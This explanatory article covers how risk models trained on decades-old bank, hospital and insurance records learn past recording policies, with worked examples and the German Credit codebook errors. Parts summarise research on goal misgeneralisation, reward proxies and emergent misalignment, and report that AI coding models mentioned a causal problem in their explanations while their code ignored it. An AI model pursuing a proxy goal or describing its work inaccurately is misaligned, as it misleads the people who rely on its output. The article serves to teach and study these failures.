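# Hidden assumptions in old institutional data and how AI models learn them

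## What institutional records contain and how models are trained on them

Institutional data are the records that banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies create in their ordinary work. A bank keeps a file on each loan, a hospital on each stay, and an insurer on each policy. Many of these files go back decades. The institutions now use them to train predictive models, which are programs that estimate from past cases how likely a new applicant is to default or a new patient is to fall ill again.

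People filled in institutional records for purposes other than training models. They followed a recording policy, meaning the rule or habit that decided whom the institution kept records on, what it wrote down, and how it coded the information. A model learns only from the resulting records, so it can mistake an effect of the policy for a trait of the person in the file. The question is when models make this mistake and how anyone would notice.

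### Records, fields and codes

A record is one row in a database, usually covering one person, loan or hospital stay. A field is one column, such as date of birth. The schema is the list of fields a database has and the values each field may take. Older schemas are often rigid. For example, American lenders report consumer accounts in a format called Metro 2. Galileo's *Metro 2 Base Segment*, a technical guide to the format, specifies that the main part of each record is exactly 426 characters long, with every field at a fixed position.

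Institutions store codes in place of words because codes save space and keep entries uniform. A codebook lists what each code in a field stands for. In the U.S. Treasury's *Credit Bureau Report Key*, for instance, status 11 means the account is current, 71 means it is 30 to 59 days past due, and 97 means the lender has written off the unpaid balance as a loss.

Without a codebook a row is close to unreadable. Here is an invented one from a hospital's discharge file for 1984:

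`2217 | 031484 | 010128 | 56 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4019 | (blank)`

| Field | Entry | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2217 | Hospital 17 in state 22 |
| Discharge date | 031484 | 14 March 1984 |
| Birth date | 010128 | 1 January 1928 |
| Age | 56 | 56, in the units of the next field |
| Age units | 1 | Years (2 = months, 3 = days) |
| Sex | 2 | Female |
| Race | 4 | Asian/Pacific Islander |
| Smoker | 0 | No |
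| Main diagnosis | 4019 | High blood pressure, type unspecified |
| Second diagnosis | (blank) | None, or none written down |

The hospital, age, sex and race codes follow a real codebook, CDC's *Contents of National Hospital Discharge Survey (NHDS) Restricted Files, 1977-1987*, which covers a US government survey of hospital stays. A neighbouring column gives the units for the age field, and a program that ignored it would read a 56-day-old baby as a 56-year-old adult. The race field is more error-prone because its codes changed. In 1977 and 1978 a 4 meant "Not Stated", but in later years it meant Asian. An analyst who combined all eleven years and applied the later key throughout would count every patient of unstated race from the first two years as Asian, and no software would raise an error.

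The birth date may be genuine, or it may be a placeholder, an ordinary-looking value such as 0 or 1 January 1900 that means "not recorded" or "assumed normal". *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) calls this a disguised missing value and traces it to compulsory fields for which no value exists yet, to people who enter false details to protect their privacy, and to defaults and guesses. In one example, a company's database requires a tax number, so the record for a new employee who doesn't have one contains 12 345 678 901 instead of the blank an optional field would have allowed.

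Some placeholders are easy to spot, such as a blood pressure of 0, but others look like real values. *Cleaning Disguised Missing Data* (Hua and Pei, 2007) describes a web form with "male" already selected, so that customers who skip the question are recorded as men, and a birthday menu that lists 1 January first. The paper also reports missing values disguised as real ones in a well-known diabetes dataset that many earlier machine-learning studies had assumed to be complete. The invented patient's 0 for smoking could also be a default that the clerk left in place because nobody had asked the patient whether she smoked.

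A missing value is a field with no entry, but the blank can still have a meaning that no codebook lists. *Data Smells in Public Datasets* (2022) describes a permit dataset in which two fields were blank in 90% of rows and held a "Y" in the rest, so the blanks evidently meant "no".

### Why institutions keep records, and why old formats last

Institutions keep records to send bills, to meet legal duties, and to underwrite, which means deciding whom to lend to or insure and at what price. Each purpose influences which fields the records include. For example, the Treasury's key includes a field that exists because of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The field's codes show whether a consumer holds an account alone, shares liability for it, or only has permission to use it.

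Doctors keep records mainly to look after patients, but payment rules and incentives influence what they measure. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) compares blood pressure readings in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Incentives make the UK readings almost complete for the whole population, while the Dutch readings are complete only for people with a chronic disease, such as diabetes, that makes blood pressure relevant. The field has the same name in both countries, but a Dutch patient's reading also reflects a doctor's judgment that the patient needed one.

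Missing data can also reflect an institution's past practices. A column published by INFORMS (2014), the professional society for operations research, mentions an aunt who bought her telephone line in the mid-1960s, when the company did not ask for a date of birth. The company began to require one after the deregulation of the 1990s, but she never changed her contract, so the field stayed empty. The blank therefore indicates that she is a long-standing customer, but an analyst who doesn't know this history might fill in the average age.

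Old formats survive mostly because replacing them is expensive. Banks, insurers and government agencies built their systems in Cobol, a programming language from 1959, and Fortune (2023) quotes a consultant at Accenture who says it is at the core of the vast majority of major banks. Estimates of the Cobol code still in use range from 220 billion to 800 billion lines. Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* explains that the old systems work reliably and that the cost of replacing them has outweighed the benefits. It also quotes Rob Klopp, then chief information officer of the US Social Security Administration, on the need to work out the business rules embedded in such systems before rewriting them.

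When an institution moves to a new system, its engineers commonly copy the stored values across, including old codes and placeholders. The people who knew why a clerk typed a particular value in 1984 may have retired long before the move. Banks have trouble reconstructing such histories even for their own risk reports. *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, from the Bank for International Settlements, lists legacy systems among the obstacles to tracing data from origin to final use.

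A change in where the data come from can also go unnoticed when the format stays the same. According to the data archive ICPSR's survey description, *National Hospital Discharge Survey, 1985*, the government first bought some of the discharge data on tape from commercial firms in 1985.

### Credit, health and insurance files

Three kinds of file supply most of the evidence on inherited errors. One is the credit bureau file, which holds the payment history that lenders and debt collectors send to Experian, Equifax and TransUnion. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) says they send billions of pieces of data a month, nearly all of it coded in the Metro 2 format. In July 2026 the trade association behind the format announced a new code for borrowers who have hired a for-profit company to negotiate their debts down (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CDIA and Metro 2 Approve New Special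 Comment Code for Debt Settlement*, 2026). Lenders will probably start using it in the second quarter of 2027. Until then, a borrower can be well into such a programme without the file showing it.

Health data come as electronic health records, which are the working files of clinics and hospitals, and as claims, which are the bills that providers send to insurers. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* lists the usual contents of a general practice record: personal details, observations, diagnoses, medicines, test results, referral letters and billing information. Patients who visit often tend to have fuller records because staff have more chances to write something down. Claims often lack clinical detail, and *A Review on the Application and Limitations of Administrative Health Care Data* adds that the codes they use can change abruptly, as in 2015, when American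 providers had to switch to a new set of diagnosis codes with nearly four times as many entries.

Insurance policy files describe the policyholder and the insured car, house or life. They also record the risk class and territory the insurer assigned to the policy, the premium, and any claims paid. The risk class is a past decision, but it is stored in the same row as facts such as the age of the car.

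### Training and testing a model

Most models built on these files are trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. The inputs, such as age, sex and diagnosis, are called features, and the recorded outcome the model is trained to predict is called the label. If a hospital wants to predict which patients will fall seriously ill again within a month of going home, its files may not contain that outcome. They do show which patients were readmitted to the same hospital, so the developers train the model to predict readmission instead. Readmission is then a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. Another common proxy is the cost of a patient's care, used in place of how ill the patient is.

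A simple model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a risk score. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The program scores the rows, compares its scores with the labels, shifts the weights a little to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. Larger models have more weights and more complex formulas, but they learn from the label in much the same way.

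A model could do well on the rows it trained on by memorising them. Developers therefore set some rows aside, perhaps 2,000 out of 10,000, and use this held-out test set only to check the finished model. A common measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case (here, a patient who came back) above a random negative one. Take five held-out patients:

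| Patient | Risk score | Came back to this hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | No |
| D | 0.3 | No |
| E | 0.1 | No |

Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. Patient A outranks C, D and E. Patient B outranks D and E but falls below C. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. The AUC measures only ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the risks would then be far too low.

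A very high AUC can be a sign that a model has learned how an office kept its records. Paz (2025), in *From Administrative Chaos to Analytical Cohorts*, examined the records of 24,133 engineering students at a Latin American public university. The type of secondary school was missing for about 98% of those who entered in the 1980s and for roughly 0.1% in the most recent decade. Paz used decade of entry, degree programme and province of birth to predict which students' school type was missing, and the model reached an AUC of 0.998. Whether a student's file included school type depended almost entirely on when and where the student had enrolled.

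### Misgeneralisation and inherited specification error

A model can score well on held-out rows and still be wrong in use. One way this happens is misgeneralisation, where a model performs well on data like its training data but is systematically wrong when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a model's weights both do well on the training data but disagree on new data. Which one training produces depends on the learning method's built-in leanings and on chance, including the random starting weights.

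*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard illustration, a video game program trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end. The program had earned its reward only by reaching the coin, but throughout training, going right had always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

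Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization resembles the way supervised models rely on unreliable features. Loan files contain many such features. For example, a bank might once have served all its farm customers, who repaid well, through branch 12. A model trained on correct repayment records would learn to give higher scores to applicants with that branch code. If the bank then merged its branches and branch 12 took on everyone in the district, the model would keep giving those applicants good scores.

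Inherited specification error is a mismatch, carried over from old records, between what a field or label is taken to mean and what it records. The target is wrong from the start, even on familiar data. If patient E in the five-patient example did fall ill again but went to a different hospital, the true positives are A, B and E. The model correctly orders only three of the six pairs they form with C and D, so its AUC for actual illness is 0.5, no better than chance. The hospital's own test would still give 0.83 because the held-out rows use the same label as the training rows, and more data from the same file would not fix this.

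A related term in AI safety is goal misspecification, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains as giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. The inherited kind differs because someone settled the meaning of the field years earlier, for billing or bookkeeping, and the developers who train on it may not realise that they have adopted a specification at all. Misspecification can also occur together with misgeneralisation, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes of AI agents. For example, the readmission model misses returns to other hospitals from its first day, and what it has learned about patients who live far away may no longer hold when a rival hospital closes.

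Misgeneralisation tends to show up in what Van Calster and colleagues call external validation, a test on people from another place, period or setting. External validation can miss an inherited specification error, because the second hospital may also count only its own returns. Detecting that error requires a measure of the outcome that matters, produced independently of the recording policy, such as a regional register of admissions to every hospital.

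Differences between groups within a file are weak evidence that its records are biased. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) rejected 45 studies at the full-text stage of their review, *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, because the studies showed differences between patient groups without evidence that bias was the cause. Rural patients, for example, may have a lower recorded rate of return to a hospital because they are healthier or because they went to another hospital nearer home.

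## Why a model learns past policy as if it were fact

In the readmission example, the label was wrong. A model can also go wrong when every label and feature is correct, because the institution influenced people's outcomes before recording them. A lender sets loan terms and a hospital gives treatment, and the recorded outcome depends partly on those decisions.

### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

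Let X stand for the features in a person's record, A for the action the institution took, and Y for the outcome it later recorded. For example, a bank reads a loan application (X), sets the terms of the loan (A), and finds out some years later whether the borrower defaulted (Y). The bank bases the terms partly on X, and the terms affect the chance of default.

Training on these records estimates P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome among people with given features. With the action written in, this is a weighted average over everything the institution might have done:

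P(Y | X) = Σₐ P(Y | X, A = a) × P(A = a | X)

The average outcome for people with features X depends on how they fare under each action a and on the old policy, which is the share of them who got each action. A model with no column for the action A estimates only this overall average. If the institution changes its policy, the average changes, even though the applicants are the same sort of people as before.

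Many decisions depend on what would happen under a different policy. A lender considering whether to waive a condition, for example, needs to know how often people with features X would default without it. Statisticians write this as P(Y(a) | X), where Y(a) is the outcome a person would have under action a, regardless of the action they actually received. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (Schulam and Saria, 2017) starts with a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because the hospital had sent such patients straight to intensive care. The paper traces the mistake to supervised learning itself, which learns relationships that the old policy created and that do not hold under a new one.

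Old records can still yield P(Y(a) | X) if three assumptions hold. The first, consistency, is that the recorded outcome of someone who got action a is their Y(a). The second is that X contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. This fails if a loan officer waived a loan condition for applicants who seemed reliable in person and nobody recorded that impression in the file. The third is overlap, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) defines as a nonzero chance of each action for every kind of person. When all three hold, P(Y(a) | X) equals P(Y | X, A = a), so an analyst can learn it from the people who got action a. Anyone can check overlap by counting, provided the file records the action. Schulam and Saria note that no statistical test can confirm assumptions like the other two.

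### The forgotten guarantors

In an invented example, a bank made 10,000 loans and required every borrower under 25 to have a guarantor, a person who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't. Staff wrote the guarantor's name on the paper file, but the database never had a column for it.

| Borrowers | Number | Default rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, with guarantor | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
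| 25 and over, no guarantor | 9,000 | 8% | 720 |
| Under 25, if they had no guarantor | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |

Nobody at the bank ever saw the last row, because no young borrower got a loan that way.

A model trained on the database learns that being under 25 halves the risk of default. Suppose the developers test it on 2,000 held-out loans, about 200 of which went to borrowers under 25. The model predicts 8 defaults among these young borrowers and 144 among the 1,800 older ones. The actual numbers are close to both predictions, so the model passes the test.

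The bank then drops the guarantor rule, perhaps because young borrowers now look so safe. The model predicts that 40 of the next 1,000 young borrowers will default, but 120 do. It also ranks young borrowers as safer than older ones, when without guarantors they are 50% more likely to default. A bank that lends to the best scores first will therefore start with its riskiest customers. If age were the model's only feature and the mix of ages stayed the same, its AUC would fall from about 0.53 on the old loans to 0.48 on the new ones, slightly worse than chance.

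A careful analyst could not have repaired this with the bank's records alone. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) gives two standard formulas for the outcome without an intervention. One fits the model only to people who went without the intervention, which leaves the bank with 9,000 older borrowers and no young ones. The other gives each of those people a weight of 1/p₀(X), where p₀(X) is the share of people with features X who went without, so that rare cases count for more. At the bank, p₀ is zero for everyone under 25, so the weight would require dividing by zero. Typing in the paper files would not help, because they contain no information about young borrowers without guarantors either. The bank would have to make some such loans or get evidence from a lender that had.

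Most institutions were less rigid than this bank, so the size of the error varies. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that a model trained on all observed outcomes will underestimate the baseline risk of people who responded well to past help. In child welfare, where hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, such a model would underestimate the risk for the families that investigation and services had helped most.

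### Why a held-out test passes the model

Developers pick the held-out test rows at random from the same file, so those people were subject to the old policy too. The test therefore compares two estimates of P(Y | X) under that policy. Loans from a second bank would reveal the guarantor error only if that bank had treated young borrowers differently.

The error came to light here once the model was in use, but in other cases it may not. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show this with a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better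 to radiotherapy, so without it these patients die even sooner, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

Conversely, a model that helps patients can look less accurate after deployment. If doctors treat the patients with high scores and the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted heart attack, and the model's AUC drops. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated everyone the same way, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the outcomes.

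Schulam and Saria measured the size of the problem in a simulation, where they knew each patient's true risk. They generated a health marker over 24 hours, with treatments that each raised it for two hours, and trained models on patients treated under policy A or policy B. All the models then scored the same test patients at the 12-hour mark. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from an ordinary model trained under B differed by an average of 0.083 from those of the same type of model trained under A. The AUC was 0.832 for the model trained under B and 0.853 for the one trained under A, so a developer who watched only the AUC would have noticed little.

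When a model was built to estimate the untreated course of the illness, its scores shifted by 0.001 between policies A and B, and its AUC was 0.872 under both. Under a third policy, which violated the model's assumptions, its scores shifted by 0.128 and its AUC fell to 0.829. The quality of the correction depends on what the analyst knows about how the doctors chose treatments.

Developers who ask an AI model to write risk-prediction code may get code that doesn't correct for past interventions. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and job training, using data that recorded who had received the intervention. Without a hint, the five newest models tried to predict what would happen without the intervention in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. Zhang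 and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because that dataset is well known in research on cause and effect. In 57% of the child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it.

A plain description of how the intervention worked and when people would use the predictions raised the success rate to 448 out of 450. This is encouraging for new data, but the people who could have written such a description for inherited records may have left decades ago.

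### Four more routes from record to error

A proxy label is a recorded outcome, Y, used in place of the outcome that matters, Y*. A model trained on Y estimates its average for people with features X, so the model's error is the average of Y − Y* for those people. If that error is the same for everyone, the scores are wrong but the ranking is unaffected. If it is larger for some groups, which is called label bias, the ranking is wrong too. This can happen when developers use the cost of care as a proxy for illness. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) call the relationship between Y* and Y a measurement model. Nobody can learn that relationship from a file that lacks Y*, so the measurement model rests on assumptions.

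*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as Y = ZY*, where Z is 1 if an earlier decision let the case through and 0 if it did not. If Y* = 1 means default, a refused applicant gets Y = 0, the same value as a borrower who repaid, so an analyst who overlooks Z will count refusals as good loans.

Even an analyst who excludes refused applicants learns only about the people someone accepted. Suppose a loan officer interviews 1,000 applicants with short credit histories and approves the 500 who seem reliable to her, of whom 25, or 5%, default. If the other 500 would have defaulted at a rate of 15%, the true rate for such applicants is 10%, but the model learns 5%. There would be no gap if the officer had relied only on recorded features and every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, but she relied on the interviews,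 which aren't in the file.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, add that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker saw. One possible cause is lack of overlap. If loan officers always refuse a certain kind of applicant, no applicant of that kind has a repayment record that could be given extra weight. Lenders have methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, but these also rest on assumptions about people who never received a loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, diagnosis, hiring, policing and financial audits.

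**Informative missingness.** Statisticians sort gaps by what caused them. Take a blank income field on a loan application:

- *Missing completely at random:* the chance of a blank is the same for everyone. A flood destroyed one box of forms, say, and the surviving forms are a fair sample.
- *Missing at random:* the chance of a blank depends only on things the file does contain. Perhaps clerks asked about income only for loans above £5,000. Among loans of similar size the gaps are then unrelated to income.
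- *Missing not at random:* the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, even after allowing for everything on file. If people with low incomes skip the question, filling the blanks with the average will make them look richer than they are.

The data cannot show which of the last two cases applies, because the evidence would be in the missing values. Paz's engineering students look close to the middle case, since other recorded fields predicted almost perfectly which values were missing. The gaps are still not easy to fill, because very few students from the 1980s have a recorded school type to copy from.

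Informative missingness doesn't match any single category in this scheme, because it is defined by whether a gap predicts the outcome. If clerks asked only large borrowers about income, and large borrowers default more, then a blank predicts repayment even though the incomes are missing at random. A model can use the blank to predict repayment for as long as the clerks keep asking only large borrowers.

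The code on file depends on both the person's true state and the coding rule in force at the time, so the same code can mean different things in different years. Suppose employment code 7 meant "self-employed" until 1995, with a 10% default rate, and "retired" afterwards, with a 2% rate. A model trained on equal numbers of each learns a 6% rate for code 7, which is wrong for both groups. The race code that changed in the American hospital survey could cause the same kind of error. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) treats changes in treatment policy as a case of dataset shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A new coding rule has a similar effect even when the patients and their care stay the same.

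The routes differ in when the harm begins:

| Route | What the model estimates | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing from the file | Outcomes under the old policy | When the policy changes |
| Proxy label | The recorded outcome | At once |
| Selective labels | Outcomes of accepted cases | At once, for people like those refused |
| Blank filled with a wrong value | Outcomes for a partly invented person | At once |
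| Blank used as a clue | The recording habit | When the habit changes |
| Code changed within the training data | A mixture of two meanings | At once |
| Code changed after training | The old meaning | When the new code arrives |

The first row needs a qualification. The bank's model forecasts correctly as long as the guarantor rule stands, but if the loan committee uses it to decide whether to keep the rule, its answer is wrong even while the rule is in force.

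### Shortcuts, underspecification and goal misgeneralisation

Between 2020 and 2022, machine-learning researchers described several related failures, mostly in image recognition and games. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) later reported that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label strengthens. An institution that applied its rules without exception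 will have produced data with very strong correlations.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates two causes of such failures. In a structural failure, the best possible predictor for the training data has to use the misleading feature. The paper cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In underspecification, many different models do equally well on the test, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily.

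The bank's database produces a structural failure. Adding the guarantor column would turn it into underspecification. Suppose the model has the form

risk = 8% + b × (under 25) + c × (has guarantor)

Suppose a lender required guarantors for all young borrowers and no one else. A model predicts default rates by starting at 8%, adding b points if the borrower is young and adding c points if the loan has a guarantor. Any b and c that add up to −4 fit the old loans perfectly, because every young borrower in them had a guarantor. With b = −4 and c = 0, the model predicts that 4% of young borrowers without guarantors will default. With b = +4 and c = −8, it predicts 12%, which is correct. Both versions get the same score when tested on the old loans. Anyone who knows what a guarantor is for would reject the first version, but a model can't learn that from these loans alone.

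D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in real hospital records, with models that predicted acute kidney injury. When they shifted the time stamps and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in models that differed only in design details or random starting values. A model trained without time stamps did equally well on the ordinary test, so it didn't need that information about hospital routine to perform well there.

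AI safety researchers study a version of this problem called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions: the training environment must be varied enough for the program to acquire real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Old records often meet the second condition. For example, every borrower under 25 in the bank's loan records had a guarantor.

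The analogy is weaker when it comes to what each system could have learned from its data. Shah and colleagues describe a simple game in which a program gains points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. They trained it on short rounds of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer rounds, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. The training data held enough evidence to distinguish collecting shields from scoring points, since the program had never earned a point for a shield. Training on rounds of 100 steps fixed the problem. The bank's database held no comparable evidence, and 100,000 more loans on the same terms would not have helped.

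Variety is also harder to get in lending than in a game, because researchers can generate as many game levels as they like, while each trial loan puts money at risk and may leave a borrower in debt. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels helped considerably in Langosco's game. If the bank had waived the guarantor for 2% of its young borrowers, it would have made only 20 such loans, with two or three expected defaults and about a one-in-thirteen chance of none.

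Shah and colleagues reserve the term for programs that had correct feedback in training and stay competent while they pursue the wrong goal. A model trained on a proxy label doesn't meet the first requirement, because its feedback was incorrect. Saying that a credit score pursues a goal is also a stretch, although their definition requires only that the behaviour fit one. The bank's model partly fits the term, since its labels were correct, but it lacked a fact it needed.

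Later work has made the theory more general and somewhat more predictive. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals are indistinguishable during training, the resulting program may follow the wrong one outside training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow topic makes a language model behave badly across many others.

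Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze-running programs to fetch objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object and then on another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and a short mathematical model could predict much of the final behaviour from the training history. If risk models behaved the same way, a bank's old model would keep some of its earlier preferences after being updated on new loans, but running mazes is very different from assessing loans. It also remains difficult to find a shortcut that nobody suspects. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses this problem for image models whose auditors do not know the misleading cues in advance.

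### When the old policy is worth learning

There is a good case for leaving these traces in. A guarantor reduces losses, and while the rule lasts, "under 25" is a reliable sign that there is one. A bank that replaced the model's 4% default rate with the 12% that applies without guarantors would forecast 120 defaults among 1,000 young borrowers and see 40. It would then overcharge good customers or turn them away. D'Amour and colleagues likewise say that whether their kidney model's use of test-ordering patterns does harm depends on how stable those patterns are. Where the failure is structural, removing the trace must also reduce accuracy somewhat on data from the old regime.

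Liu and colleagues defend institutions that predict medical costs, which a machine-learning researcher might regard as a naive mistake. Hospitals collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so those data record costs.

How well the defence holds depends on the decision. The bank's finance department needs the default rate with guarantors in place so that it can set money aside for next year's losses, and the model estimates that rate. The loan committee is deciding whether to drop guarantors, so it needs the default rate without them, which the model has never estimated. The same problem arises when a model is used in a new place. *Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (2023) gives the example of a model built where most patients can get an effective treatment. Such a model is likely to miss high-risk patients in places where few can get it.

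Policies also change more often than the people who maintain models may realise. Liu and colleagues use Koepke and Robinson's term "zombie predictions" for risk scores that are too high because they don't account for recent reforms, such as court services that help people awaiting trial stay out of trouble. Once someone notices the change, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on new data. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) develops a way to adapt the old model when retraining is too expensive. The method requires the old and new settings to differ only in who gets the treatment.

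### Can one label be better than another?

The formulas above assume a true outcome Y* that a label may not match. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every ground truth (the reference data that developers train and test against) is a human construction, even when it consists of sensor readings. People choose what to measure, which instrument to use, who assigns the labels, and which categories exist. If so, it may seem that nobody can call a label wrong, but can only say that it differs from other labels.

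Högberg and colleagues' own examples don't support so strong a reading. In one, researchers sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and their model reached 74% accuracy. A new model with 5 broader types reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set is right until one knows what it will be used for, and that people planning a rover landing would have to decide which distinctions matter.

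Another example is a well-known mushroom dataset whose makers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. That label is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat but bad for a chemist who wants to know which ones contain a toxin, and the dataset no longer shows which species' edibility was unknown. Högberg and colleagues use "situated reliability" to mean reliability for a stated context, and within a context some labels are better than others. They say that ignoring the choices behind a dataset makes it harder to find better ones.

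Guerdan and colleagues describe ways to make the comparison. One is to train a model on one proxy and check it against several other outcomes that experts also consider relevant. Another is the Oracle Test, taken from Chouldechova and colleagues, which asks what concerns would remain if a model predicted the label perfectly. A perfect predictor of readmission to one hospital would still miss patients readmitted elsewhere, so a regional register is the better label for finding those who need follow-up care, although people constructed that too. The first hospital's own readmissions may be the right choice for planning its beds.

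The objection also fails for the guarantor example. The definition of "default" is a convention, and a bank could set it at 60 days late or 90. But once the bank has chosen, the number of young borrowers who default either matches the forecast or doesn't.

The claim is stronger where people disagree about what the model should predict. Creditworthiness might mean the chance that someone repays a loan on the terms offered, or the chance that they would repay on terms they could afford. No independent outcome can show which of the two a lender should predict.

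## Errors found by rereading codebooks: the German credit data

Researchers can find some inherited errors by rereading old documents and discovering that a code means something other than what its users believed. This requires neither new data nor inspecting a model. The best-known case is the German Credit dataset, which researchers have used since the 1990s to test credit models and, later, methods for making models fair.

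### The file and its history

The dataset describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) identifies the bank as most likely Hypo Bank, where Walter Häußler worked. He used the data in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis on automated lending decisions. The best-known version is *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online library of datasets.

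Each row has 20 features and a label, which is "good" if the borrower paid every instalment on time and "bad" if not. There are 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Whoever drew the sample deliberately included extra bad loans, so the 30% share is much higher than the bank's real share. The file also covers only people whom a bank clerk had approved, so it has the problem of selective labels.

Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether models treat groups of people equitably. German Credit appeared in 35 of them, making it the third most popular dataset.

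### What the 1994 codebook got wrong

In 2019 Ulrike Grömping, a statistician in Berlin, published a corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). She worked from another copy of the data, held at a Munich university, and from several German-language sources. The main trouble was in the English codebook, where many labels stood next to the wrong codes. Here are some of them, with the share of bad loans under each code in the 1994 file:

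| Field and code | 1994 label | Corrected label | Borrowers | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account, A11 | Overdrawn | No account | 274 | 49% |
| Checking account, A14 | No account | 200 marks or more | 394 | 12% |
| Credit history, A30 | No credits, or all repaid duly | Past delays in paying | 40 | 63% |
| Credit history, A34 | Critical account, or credits elsewhere | All credits at this bank repaid duly | 293 | 17% |
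| Property, A121 | Real estate | None or unknown | 282 | 21% |
| Property, A124 | None or unknown | Real estate | 154 | 44% |
| Housing, A152 | Own | Rent | 713 | 26% |
| Foreign worker, A201 | Yes | No | 963 | 31% |
| Foreign worker, A202 | No | Yes | 37 | 11% |

According to the 1994 labels, fewer than 5% of a regional German bank's borrowers were German. Under the same labels, customers with a "critical account" were among the bank's best payers, while those who had always repaid duly were among its worst.

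The list of loan purposes in the 1994 codebook was off by one place. It began with "new car" when it should have begun with "other", so every later purpose was matched to the wrong code. The most common loans, labelled as being for radios and televisions, were really for furniture. The codebook labelled one code "(vacation - does not exist?)" because no loan carried it. That code meant education, and the holiday loans were labelled "retraining".

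Odd results like these can suggest that a label is wrong, but they can't establish what a code means. The corrected property labels make the pattern stranger, since owners of real estate now have the worst record and people with no known property have the best. Perhaps clerks approved people without property only if they looked strong in other ways. Without the German documents, an analyst who relied on common sense would have kept the wrong property labels.

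Other numeric fields contain codes for bands rather than measurements. The instalment rate, described in 1994 as a "percentage of disposable income", runs from 1 to 4. A 4 means that instalments take less than 20% of the borrower's disposable income, and a 1 means 35% or more, so the highest number marks the lightest burden. The loan amounts are transformed values that keep the order of the originals, and neither the formula nor the original figures survive. Any profit calculated from that column is therefore off by an unknown amount.

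### Why the file can't show who was a woman

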